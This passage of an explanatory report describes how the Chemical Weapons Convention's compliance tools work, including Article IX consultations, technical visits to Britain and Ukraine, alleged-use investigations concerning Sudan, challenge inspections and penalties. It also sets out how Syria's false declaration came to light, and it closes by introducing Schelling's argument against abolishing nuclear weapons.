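| Technical assistance visit | A state that wants help on its own territory | Depends on how soon the two sides agree terms | The host or the Secretariat, by not agreeing | Usually which chemical is present |
| Investigation of alleged use | A member that reports an attack | A team leaves within 24 hours, or the Director-General explains the delay | The Council, if one member has accused another | Whether an attack happened, and clues to the chemical's origin |
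| Challenge inspection | Any member, against any other | 12 hours' notice, then up to 108 hours before entry | Three quarters of the Council, within 12 hours | What is at the site |

### Asking for an explanation

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, members should first try to settle doubts about compliance by talking to each other, though they may skip this step. A government asked about its compliance has ten days to answer. If the question goes through the Executive Council instead, the Director-General forwards it within 24 hours, and the government again has ten days to answer.

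A state that finds the answer inadequate can ask for more, and the Council may have the Director-General assemble experts to examine the available information. The state can then request a special session of the Council. If the doubt remains after 60 days, or the matter is urgent, the state can also request a special session of the whole Conference.

This procedure depends on the accused government's willingness to answer. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members put four questions to Russia about the novichok poisoning that Alexei Navalny had survived the year before. Russia denied responsibility and sent its own questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Neither side was satisfied with the other's answers, according to *OPCW*, Quinn's summary of that year's Conference. In March 2026 Britain was again pressing Russia to answer questions under Article IX, this time about Navalny's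 death in prison.

### Inviting experts to Salisbury and Ukraine

A government can also invite OPCW experts to its own territory. Britain did so after the Salisbury attack of March 2018, in which a novichok nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, but the OPCW did not name a culprit.

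The accusation against Russia is therefore a British finding. In December 2025 a British public inquiry also held Russia responsible for the 2018 death of Dawn Sturgess in nearby Amesbury, after she handled a perfume bottle containing the nerve agent. Britain's ambassador, Rampling, said in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that Russian intelligence agents had discarded the bottle after poisoning the Skripals. Russia denies responsibility and, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, also denies ever having developed or produced novichoks.

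If Britain is right, Russia had kept or made a small amount of novichok outside its declared stockpile, which it had finished destroying months before the attack. Russia had declared no novichok, so the attack did not show that inspectors had miscounted the declared stockpile.

Ukraine has received three technical assistance visits, which the Secretariat reported on in November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025. Ukrainian investigators had collected grenade and soil samples along the front line. The visiting experts confirmed that Ukraine had maintained the chain of custody, the record of who held each sample between collection and analysis. Two laboratories tested the samples independently, and both found the tear agent CS, which armies may not use as a method of warfare. The OPCW explained that Ukraine had asked only for help identifying the chemicals, so the reports do not establish who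 used them.

Ukraine then investigated one attack itself, the use of CS near Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, on 20 September 2024. The OPCW published the 79-page report at Ukraine's request in November 2026, according to Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*. In the report, Ukraine blames Russian troops. The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's methods met its technical standards, which makes the evidence more credible but does not make the conclusion an OPCW finding. Ukraine also counts about 14,000 cases of Russian use, far more than outside experts have examined.

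Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, rejected the report, arguing that it rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). He also accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals and says Russia regularly gives the OPCW evidence of this, the state news agency RIA Novosti reports in *Россия передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов, рассказал постпред* (2026).

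In response to the Ukrainian report, officials from 34 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement asking the OPCW to help identify the perpetrators (Fenbert (2026), *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*). At present the Secretariat can identify perpetrators on its own authority only in Syria. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) traces this limit to a June 2018 decision, in which members told the Secretariat to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria but endorsed independent investigations in other countries only in principle. The Director-General recalled that a power to name perpetrators in any member state had been "out of the question" at the time. Members would have to grant that power case by case. Until they do, the Secretariat can lend its expertise to a country's own investigation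 if that country asks.

Technical visits can also stall before they begin. Russia requested one on 7 July 2025, over what it described as an intention to use chemical weapons in Ukraine. The Secretariat replied the same day and sent written questions two weeks later. Russia answered them on 17 September, and the two sides were still discussing legal and technical points in March 2026. A host must sign an agreement protecting the team's members and independence before the team travels, so a dispute over its terms can delay a visit indefinitely.

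### Investigating an alleged attack in Sudan

Inspectors have much wider powers in an investigation of alleged use. A state may request one because it believes it was attacked or because it accuses another member. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part XI Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* sets out the rules. The Director-General must send a team as soon as it can travel safely.

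The team may enter any area that the attack could have affected, as well as hospitals and refugee camps. It may take samples, interview witnesses and doctors, see medical records where they exist and take part in autopsies. The team must submit its final report within 30 days of returning. The report must include anything that might reveal where the chemical came from, such as impurities in a sample, but Part XI does not require the team to name the attacker.

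By March 2026 nobody had used these powers in Sudan, and the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request. Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023. Shortly before the Council's session of July 2025, Benin, Chad and Mauritania, supported by Guinea-Bissau, asked Sudan under Article IX to clarify allegations that chemical weapons had been used. Sudan replied, and the governments began a dialogue under the Council's supervision. The matter was still with the Council in March 2026.

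Meanwhile, journalists and former inspectors have gathered evidence without official access. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) describes a 32-page report by former OPCW officials, who interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. Two witnesses separately described a military aircraft and barrel-like objects over the Al-Jaili oil refinery, north of Khartoum, in September 2024, and recalled that about 20 workers then had trouble breathing. The investigators found the accounts credible and consistent, and two investigators thought the chemical might have been chlorine. But they could not identify it for certain and did not conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon.

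The Washington Post published a more serious allegation in September 2026. Documents from Middle Eastern security officials pointed to a stock of 290 chemical munitions and the diversion of chlorine meant for civilian use. The experts the newspaper consulted thought the material credible but cautioned that proof would require access to the sites and witnesses.

Sudan denies using chemical weapons and set up a national committee to investigate the allegations. In March 2026 Britain urged it to publish the results without further delay. That November Sudan told the Conference that the committee had begun the necessary steps to check the allegations, Sudan's state news agency reported (allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026)).

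Delay helps whoever is responsible, because evidence can be lost. Medical records from the refinery's clinic could show when the workers fell ill, but only if someone has kept them. An investigation is also more complicated because the Rapid Support Forces controlled the refinery at the time of the alleged attack. When a government does not control the territory where an attack may have happened, the OPCW has to work with the UN Secretary-General.

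Sudan also sits on the Executive Council, which is handling the case. Sudan will lose its seat in May 2027. This may be ordinary rotation, since Rwanda is leaving at the same time, but allAfrica presents it as a diplomatic setback.

### How a challenge inspection would work

A challenge inspection is the only way to get inspectors into a suspected site against its government's wishes. The requesting state writes to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must specify the country, the kind of site, the rule it thinks the country is breaking and the information behind its suspicion, but it may withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspection. The accused government must get at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, compared with five days for a routine visit to a dye factory.

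The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Stopping it takes the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31 of the 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to vote against the inspection, so it would go ahead if nine abstained. If the rule had required 31 votes in favour, the same nine abstentions would have stopped it.

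The accused government cannot lawfully refuse the inspection, but it can delay it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lets it dispute the boundary of the site and propose a wider one. It must take the inspectors to that wider boundary within 36 hours of their arrival in the country, and the two sides can then argue for another 72 hours. Inspectors must get access to the area originally requested within 108 hours of arrival. Because the government may get only 12 hours' notice before they arrive, it could have up to 120 hours in total before they enter an undeclared site, the same five days that the dye factory gets.

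But inspectors spend part of this time watching the exits. The host must start recording departing vehicles no later than 12 hours after the team arrives, and inspectors take over when they reach the boundary. They can take air and soil samples there and check departing vehicles, but they may not search departing staff or private cars. With the minimum notice, the host could have 24 hours before anyone has to record what leaves. This might be enough time to move papers or a few containers, but a production line and contaminated soil would be much harder to remove.

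Once inside, inspectors negotiate managed access building by building. The host may use the same protective measures as a factory owner, and in exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to part of the site. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation.

The host may also restrict the analysis of samples to scheduled chemicals and the substances they break down into. This protects commercial and military secrets, but it could prevent inspectors from looking for a new nerve agent that is not on any schedule, even though such an agent would be illegal as a weapon under the general purpose criterion.

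The inspection may last 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. The requesting state may send an observer, and if the host refuses to admit the observer, the final report must record the refusal. The inspectors report the facts and how far the host cooperated. The Council then judges whether the host has broken the convention and whether the requesting state abused the procedure. If it finds abuse, it considers charging the requesting state for some of the cost.

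### Why no member has requested one

No member had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, and the Director-General did not mention one when he reviewed the open cases in March 2026. Yet members have often suspected one another. The United States doubts Russia's declaration, for example, and Cuba has accused the United States of violating the convention at its Guantanamo Bay base.

An accuser might fear that inspectors would find nothing. The information could be wrong, as it was about Iraq's depots before the 2003 war, or the accused government could have moved the evidence before they arrived. That government could then present the result as proof of its innocence. The accuser also has to explain its suspicion, which might expose an informant or reveal what its satellites can detect.

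A government considering an inspection request might also fear retaliation. Russia answered questions about Navalny with questions of its own, and it could respond to an inspection request by requesting one in return. Any government with secret military laboratories has reason to avoid such an exchange, even if those laboratories make no chemical weapons.

Governments also have less demanding options than a challenge inspection, and these sometimes fit the case better. After Salisbury, Britain already had samples of the poison and could invite the OPCW to test them. A challenge inspection in Russia would have required Britain to name the place where someone had made or stored a very small amount. In Ukraine the main dispute is who used the CS, and searching a distant factory would probably not settle it.

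The procedure may well have deterred some cheating, because a government that might have to admit inspectors at 12 hours' notice has good reason not to keep an illegal arsenal at a site that others could identify. But nobody can count the violations it prevented, and deterrence doesn't explain why governments that already believe another state is cheating have not used the procedure. The political risk and the poor odds of finding proof seem a better explanation.

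The lack of requests may also be making the problem worse. A first request after nearly three decades would be a major diplomatic event, whereas a tenth might have been fairly routine. Some officials and outside analysts have warned that a procedure nobody uses will lose credibility and stop deterring violations.

### Penalties and the Security Council veto

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XII Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance* sets out the penalties. If a state does not correct a problem by the date the Executive Council has set, the Conference may restrict or suspend its rights until it does. When a violation could seriously damage the convention, the Conference may recommend collective measures, but each government decides whether to take them. The Conference must refer especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

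Article XII does not provide for expelling a member, although *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) states that the OPCW can do so. Expulsion would be a strange penalty, since it would free a violator from inspection. A suspended state keeps all its obligations, as Syria did after the Conference suspended its rights in 2021.

The Conference needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting for decisions of this kind. Several countries, including Pakistan, want it to act only by consensus because they think votes divide the members and make the organisation more political. They may be right about the divisions, but under a strict consensus rule an accused state could block its own punishment.

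The Security Council has much more power, because it can order every country to impose sanctions. But any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 2015 the Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and the team blamed Syrian forces for some attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, then vetoed renewing the team's mandate, and the team stopped work in November 2017 with several important cases uninvestigated. Russia can also use its veto to protect itself when it is accused of using chemical weapons, as it has been over Salisbury and Ukraine.

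Governments can still impose sanctions on their own. The United States did so in 2024, after concluding that Russia's army had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons. Wasil points out that the OPCW did not officially investigate the allegations. The new sanctions probably added little, because Russia was already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine. Russia has also lost its seat on the Executive Council.

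Weak penalties make inspections less effective as a deterrent. If a veto and loyal allies reduced a government's losses from exposure to twice what it gains from the weapons, it would be deterred only if the chance of exposure were above 50%. The chance that routine factory inspections would expose a violation is far lower.

### What findings achieve without punishment

The OPCW's findings still limit what an accused government can plausibly deny. After the laboratory results from Ukraine, it is hard to argue that there was no CS at the front, so the dispute is now about who used it. Russia denies the accusation and makes the same one against Ukraine, which implies that it accepts the rule, at least in public. This has not protected Ukrainian soldiers, since allegations were still increasing in March 2026.

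The findings matter most to governments that distrust the accuser. Britain and Ukraine each had a strong interest in blaming Russia, and many governments remember the false claims about Iraq's weapons. Results from independent laboratories give these governments a better reason to support sanctions or vote against a violator in The Hague. Prosecutors can also use well-documented evidence years later, if the attackers lose power or travel abroad.

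But the OPCW can provide this only if a government lets its experts in or another member is willing to demand an inspection. The African governments that questioned Sudan had not gone further by March 2026. Governments that want to act must therefore rely on witness accounts and documents from foreign security officials, and Sudan can dismiss both more easily than it could dismiss results from the OPCW's laboratories.

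## Syria's false declaration and its exposure

The OPCW had far more authority in Syria than it has had in Sudan or Ukraine. Its experts questioned the government's declaration for more than a decade, and from 2018 its investigators could name those responsible for attacks. Even so, President Bashar al-Assad's government kept part of its chemical weapons programme hidden until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

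### Ghouta and the threat of air strikes

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the outskirts of Damascus. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) gives an estimate of 1,400 deaths, though some estimates are lower. UN inspectors, who were already in Damascus to examine earlier allegations, confirmed within weeks that sarin had been used, but they had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets.

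Syria was then outside the convention. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, Assad's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined on 14 September 2013 under pressure from both powers, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, and the convention took effect there a month later. On 27 September, UN Security Council resolution 2118 made the disarmament compulsory. It provided for penalties if Syria failed to comply, but the Council would have to approve them in a later vote, which Russia could veto.

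Assad was fighting a civil war that he might lose, and he joined the convention to avoid an attack, not because he had decided that the weapons were useless. He had to hand over enough of them to satisfy Washington, but he had good reason to keep some and leave them out of his declaration.

### Removing 1,300 tonnes during a war

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, mostly ingredients not yet made into finished agent. It also disclosed 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website about Arab politics. The convention's original members had ten years to destroy their most dangerous weapons, but the Executive Council gave Syria only until mid-2014.

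Building destruction plants in a war zone would have been slow and dangerous, so governments agreed to ship the chemicals abroad. Because the convention forbids members to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, resolution 2118 had to authorise the shipments. The OPCW and the UN both wanted to lead the operation. Üzümcü, then head of the OPCW, recalled that UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon settled this by proposing a joint mission under a coordinator who reported to both of them. More than 30 countries and the European Union paid into the mission's trust fund.

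The last declared chemicals left the port of Latakia in June 2014. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous of them at sea, and plants in several countries had destroyed the rest by January 2016. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

Removing a declared arsenal in about nine months, during a civil war, was a remarkable feat. Syria had then reached verified zero.

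### Doubts about the list

The Technical Secretariat distrusted Syria's declaration from the beginning. In 2014 it set up a Declaration Assessment Team, which compared the declaration with samples, documents and interviews with people who had worked in the programme. When the team found a discrepancy, it opened an "outstanding issue" and asked the Syrian government to explain. The 26 issues it opened concerned large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or whose fate nobody could verify.

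The government could slow this work by not cooperating. It refused a visa to one of the team's experts, and the team held no formal consultations with Syrian officials for more than two and a half years. The United Nations reported that the 25th round took place only in the autumn of 2023, and gaps in the declaration remained afterwards. In the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (October 2025), the Executive Council described the whole period as "more than 11 years of obstruction".

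Samples and interviews can show that a declaration is wrong without showing where the missing weapons are. If inspectors find traces of a nerve agent in a building where the government denies having handled any, they know that someone is lying or mistaken. They still don't know whether the agent is in a bunker 100 kilometres away or the army has already used it.

### Chlorine and sarin after 2013

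Government helicopters were dropping chlorine on northern towns by April 2014, before the last declared chemicals had left the country. Removing the stockpile could not have prevented this, because Syria still had chlorine for treating water.

The sarin attacks were much stronger evidence of a false declaration. In March 2017 aircraft twice attacked the town of Ltamenah with sarin, and on 4 April they attacked nearby Khan Shaykhun, where more than 80 people died. By then Syria officially had no sarin or ingredients for it, so it must have kept some back or made more, either of which would have broken the convention. The Executive Council reasoned the same way in 2020, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition*. Abdulghany heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group that opposed Assad.

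The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. A year later chlorine killed dozens of people in Douma, a town in Ghouta, and the United States struck again, this time with Britain and France.

### Who checked what

Governments divided the questions about Syria among several teams, partly because Russia and others would accept some inquiries but not others.

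| Team | Active | Question | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration Assessment Team | 2014–2025 | Is the declaration accurate and complete? | An issue stays open until Syria gives an explanation that the evidence supports |
| Fact-Finding Mission | From 2014 | Did anyone use a toxic chemical as a weapon? | Reasonable grounds |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, with the UN | 2015–2017 | Who was responsible? | Three grades: sufficient, substantial or overwhelming evidence |
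| Investigation and Identification Team | From 2018 | Who was responsible, in cases the joint mechanism had not decided? | Reasonable grounds |

In June 2025 the Director-General brought the OPCW's own Syrian teams together in an Office of Special Missions, which keeps their separate mandates.

"Reasonable grounds" means the evidence would lead a careful person to believe something happened. UN commissions of inquiry often use this standard. It is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court would need, so investigators can name an air force or a unit without convicting anyone. The standard suits a body that decides whether a government has kept a treaty.

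By 2024, the Fact-Finding Mission had found that toxic chemicals were used, or probably used, as weapons in 20 cases. The two attribution teams have named those responsible for 13 attacks.

| Attack | Chemical | Responsible | Team and year of finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes, April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian forces | Joint mechanism, 2016 |
| Sarmin and Qmenas, March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian forces | Joint mechanism, 2016 |
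| Marea, August 2015 | Mustard gas | Islamic State | Joint mechanism, 2016 |
| Marea, September 2015 | Mustard gas | Islamic State | Identification team, 2024 |
| Umm Hawsh, September 2016 | Mustard gas | Islamic State | Joint mechanism, 2017 |
| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian forces | Identification team, 2026 |
| Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian forces | Identification team, 2020 |
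| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian forces | Joint mechanism, 2017 |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian forces | Identification team, 2021 |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian forces | Identification team, 2023 |

Syrian forces were responsible for ten of these attacks and the Islamic State group for three. The Ghouta attack is missing from this count because it predates all of the teams, and neither attribution team has reported on it.

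The joint mechanism compared the sarin from Khan Shaykhun with chemicals that Syria had handed over from its declared stockpile, and found impurities typical of Syria's own production. The OPCW would not have had these samples without the disarmament of 2014.

In a report published on 22 January 2026, the OPCW found that a helicopter had dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder on a cave system in a valley in Kafr Zeita on the evening of 1 October 2016. The helicopter was under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit. The attack injured 35 people and affected dozens more. The investigation ran from March 2024 to December 2025, beginning under Assad and ending under a government that let the team into the country and gave it original documents. The OPCW told its members that the identification team had never had access to Syria before February 2025 and had reached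 its earlier conclusions from outside the country.

### The Russian veto and the vote in The Hague

Russia's vetoes in the Security Council ended the joint mechanism. The first came on 24 October 2017, two days before the mechanism blamed Syria for the attack on Khan Shaykhun, and two more followed in November.

Other governments then moved the work to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. At a special session in June 2018, the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to have the Technical Secretariat identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Within three years of Russia ending the earlier team, its replacement was publishing similar findings.

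### The objections from Damascus and Moscow

Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. They often accused rebels of staging attacks to provoke Western intervention. The best support for this claim came from the dispute over Douma, in which two former OPCW inspectors objected to the Fact-Finding Mission's report and a leaked engineering assessment suggested that someone had placed the gas cylinders by hand.

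The Director-General replied in 2020 that neither inspector had seen all the evidence. This did not satisfy the critics, and the OPCW would have done better to answer their technical points sooner and in public. The identification team answered them in January 2023, after asking outside experts to model how the cylinders had fallen. It concluded that at least one government helicopter had dropped two cylinders on apartment buildings and that 43 people had died. It also investigated the possibility of a staged attack and found no concrete evidence for it.

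Syria and Russia also complained that investigators relied on samples and witnesses from rebel-held areas and often did not visit the site. This was a fair concern, since the people who collected the samples wanted Assad to fall. But the Syrian government had kept the identification team out of the country. Once the team had access, at Kafr Zeita, its findings were consistent with its earlier ones.

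Russia also objected on legal grounds, arguing that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the Conference had exceeded its powers in 2018. The convention does not mention attribution teams, so the point was arguable. But the convention requires the Conference to take the measures necessary to ensure compliance, and it is hard to see how members could respond to a violation without asking who committed it. Russia's own vetoes had also kept the Security Council from assigning blame.

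Russia accused the Secretariat of keeping the Syrian case open for political reasons. Its representative repeated this in September 2026, arguing that members could have settled everything much earlier if the Secretariat had acted in good faith for the past ten years, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The discoveries of that year are the best evidence against this accusation, because they show that if the Secretariat had closed the case in 2016, it would have certified a declaration that left out a production facility, a nerve agent ingredient and dozens of munitions.

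### Ninety days and a suspension

After the Ltamenah report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days from 9 July 2020 to declare where its forces had made and kept the weapons they used in March 2017. Syria also had to declare every chemical weapon it still possessed, including any chlorine it was not keeping for lawful purposes, and resolve all the outstanding issues, but it met none of these demands.

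In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Executive Council, stand for election to the Council or hold office in either. It could still attend meetings and submit documents. No member had received such a penalty before, according to Newsday.

The suspension embarrassed Assad's government but did it very little harm. The government was already under heavy Western sanctions and depended on Russia and Iran for survival, and a vote in The Hague would not have helped it win the war. The government completed none of the three measures in the following three and a half years. Penalties of this kind probably work better on a country that cares about its standing and its trade.

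### What the new government let inspectors see

Assad fled on 8 December 2024. The next day the Secretariat reminded Syria in writing that its obligations remained in force, since a change of government does not release a state from a treaty. Two months later Fernando Arias became the first head of the OPCW to visit Syria. The new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised to resolve the outstanding issues, and inspectors began work in March 2025.

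Besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, the Secretariat had information about more than 100 others that might have been part of the programme. By March 2026 it had visited 20 locations, taken 19 samples and scanned more than 50,000 pages that Syrian officials had handed over in 34 sealed boxes. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents, and samples from another site showed signs of nerve agents. The OPCW concluded that Assad's officials had deliberately left important parts of the programme out of their declaration.

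The work was slow even with a willing government. At the pace of that first year, visiting 100 locations would take about five years. Seven of the 26 outstanding issues had been resolved by March 2026, and the other 19 were still open at the end of June. A document may show how many bombs a factory filled without showing what happened to them afterwards.

The country was also dangerous. Israel bombed what its foreign minister called Syria's "residual chemical weapons capabilities" soon after Assad fell, to keep them away from extremists. The strikes may have removed a threat but may also have destroyed evidence. Further air strikes in July 2025 delayed a visit. In March 2026 OPCW staff had to leave because of the war between Iran, the United States and Israel, and returned only after security improved that spring. The new government did not have full control around Latakia, where many people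 had supported Assad.

On 24 December, during one of these delays, someone removed the 75 gas cylinders near Aleppo. Both sides had agreed to postpone the visit because the base was unsafe, and the Secretariat had asked the Syrian authorities to keep the cylinders where they were. When the inspectors arrived about a month later, they also found 14 large storage containers empty.

The Syrian army opened an investigation but had not reported final results by late May. The cylinders may well have gone to the scrapyard because a local officer didn't know what they were or wanted to sell the metal. Even so, the OPCW could no longer establish what they had contained. It circulated its complaint to all members within about a week, although this embarrassed a government whose help it needed. It was right to do so, because the Secretariat's findings would be worth little if it overlooked a friendly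 government's lapses.

### The munitions found in May 2026

In November 2025 the Director-General told members that the Secretariat expected to find undeclared parts of the programme at five sites in the north-west. The Syrian authorities needed several months to make the area safe enough to visit. In May 2026 an OPCW team went to several high-priority locations in the northern coastal and central regions and found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

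Syria's mission to the OPCW said there were more than 70 munitions, as well as raw ingredients for sarin, according to Security Council Report (2026), which follows the Council's work. Police had arrested 18 suspects. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told The National that several had been major generals under Assad and that at least four were on European, British or American sanctions lists (*Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons*, 2026).

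Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets of the type used at Ghouta (United Nations (2026)). Investigators had inferred those types from fragments and craters, so the discovery of intact examples in Syrian government stores supports the earlier findings. It does not prove who ordered or carried out any particular attack.

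Russia's representative told supporters of the OPCW to "cool their ardour". He argued that the organisation had long ago compromised itself and that experts should examine the findings without political bias, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The request for careful examination was reasonable because Syria's new leaders had fought Assad and wanted to see him blamed. The OPCW should check what they hand over as strictly as it checked what he declared. Before any destruction began, its inspectors compared the munitions with Syria's new inventory and found that they matched.

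On 15 June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical for making nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, at Homs and at Al-Qutayfah, north of Damascus. The munitions could not be used as chemical weapons until they were filled, but a government that intended to give up such weapons had no reason to hide them.

In August OPCW inspectors at Al-Qutayfah verified the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under OPCW verification since 2014. In November Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, also under OPCW verification (Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). The OPCW itself announced the destruction of the bombs, but the claim about the missile comes from the Syrian government. It is plausible, since the OPCW had already approved a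 plan for the site.

### Rights restored before the work was done

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would get its rights back once the Director-General reported that it had completed all three measures. As of May 2026, it had completed none. The new government could not easily complete them, because the people who knew where everything was had fled, died or gone into hiding.

In November 2025 the Conference got round this by letting the Executive Council restore the rights after "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). On 9 July 2026 the Council restored the rights by consensus, adopting a proposal that Qatar had submitted and 66 other members had sponsored. In a statement quoted by DW, the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall.

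The United States and Russia both supported the decision, which is rare on Syria. The decision was sensible because members had imposed the penalty in response to Assad's obstruction, and keeping it would have punished the people now opening the bunkers. But members did lower a condition they had set themselves. A future violator might argue that it too deserves credit for partial progress, regardless of the decision's wording on precedent. The better protection is that Syria's obligations did not change, so it still has to resolve the 19 issues and inspectors can still visit.

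Syria's chemical weapons may never be fully accounted for. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told *Arms Control Today* that he did not expect a 100% accurate declaration. Some experts warn that more weapons may be buried or open to theft, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Funding is less of a concern than it was, because by August 2026 the Secretariat's trust fund covered the expected costs of its Syrian missions through 2027, but Syria's own teams still need equipment and training.

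### How well the inspection system worked

The OPCW suspected as early as 2014 that Syria's declaration was false, whereas Libya's hidden shells had escaped attention until a new government reported them. One difference was that the OPCW had a dedicated team for Syria, which kept asking questions after the declared weapons were gone. A detailed declaration also gave the team something to test, since a false account of a large programme must match thousands of purchases, production records and chemical traces. The team could not prove what was missing, but for more than a decade the Secretariat refused to call the declaration accurate and complete, despite pressure to close the case.

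Inspectors did not find the hidden weapons while Assad ruled. They discovered more in the 14 months after March 2025 than in the previous 11 years, and the main change was that the new government wanted them to succeed. A challenge inspection might have helped earlier, but the country requesting it would have needed to know which of more than 100 locations to name, and Assad's government could have moved a few dozen bombs before inspectors got in.

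The system also failed to prevent the use of chemical weapons. Membership, inspection and public blame did not stop the chlorine attacks, and inspectors gave no warning of the attack on Khan Shaykhun. The United States struck Syria in April 2017, but attacks on Saraqib and Douma followed within about a year. No team has assigned blame for any attack after Douma, although the OPCW is still investigating an alleged one in May 2019. The strikes of 2018 may have helped deter further attacks, but the government was also winning the war by then and had less need of gas.

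The investigators did better at establishing responsibility. They named the side responsible for 13 attacks. They blamed the Islamic State group as well as the government when the evidence pointed that way, which makes them harder to dismiss as partisan. But their findings came late, and the victims at Kafr Zeita waited more than nine years for them.

Criminal prosecutions over chemical weapons use in Syria are only now becoming possible. The United Nations reported that in April 2026 Syrian authorities arrested a former major general, Adnan Abboud Hilweh, in connection with the Ghouta attack. In September Syria's ambassador told the Security Council that his country was preparing its first court hearing on the use of chemical weapons. The OPCW passes its evidence to a UN body that builds case files for prosecutors.

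### What the partial disarmament removed

Although Syria's declaration was false, the disarmament of 2014 eliminated about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities, and everything that inspectors have reported finding since is small by comparison. Assad's forces used sarin again, but no later attack killed nearly as many people as the one on Ghouta. Fear of American strikes may be part of the reason, since another massacre on that scale would have made them almost certain. But the smaller arsenal probably mattered too, because a government with only a few hidden bombs has to ration them.

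Removing the declared stockpile also kept it away from other groups. The Islamic State group overran large parts of Syria in 2014, including several military bases, and was willing to use mustard gas when it could get it. Ten years later Assad's army collapsed within two weeks, and soldiers abandoned their posts across the country. Looters, militias and foreign air forces then reached many of the sites before any inspector did. They would have reached the declared stockpile too if it had still been in its bunkers.

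## Why the ban has mostly held although rebuilding is possible

Assad was fighting for survival and kept chemical weapons because he wanted to use them. Most governments that could make such weapons have not tried, although the convention let them keep their chemists and factories. A well-known argument against abolishing nuclear weapons implies that this restraint would not last.

### The case against nuclear zero

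Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, gave the argument its best-known recent form. Schelling was an economist who had studied nuclear deterrence for half a century. His reasoning has four steps:

1. The knowledge and industry needed to make the weapon remain after governments destroy the last one.
2. In a crisis, each side has reason to rebuild before its rival does.
3. The first side to rebuild gains a decisive advantage.
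4. A world without the weapon is therefore unstable.

For Schelling, whether a country "had" the bomb depended on how many it could build and how quickly. The United States took about five years to build its first two, but India might need only a few weeks to rebuild after disarming. A government could also get a head start by keeping some plutonium, since enough for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of Schelling's refrigerator.

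He wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." As war approached, every responsible government would have to assume its rivals were rebuilding, and would hurry to do the same. The first to finish could bomb the other's laboratories, demand surrender or insist on sending in teams to dismantle the rival programme.

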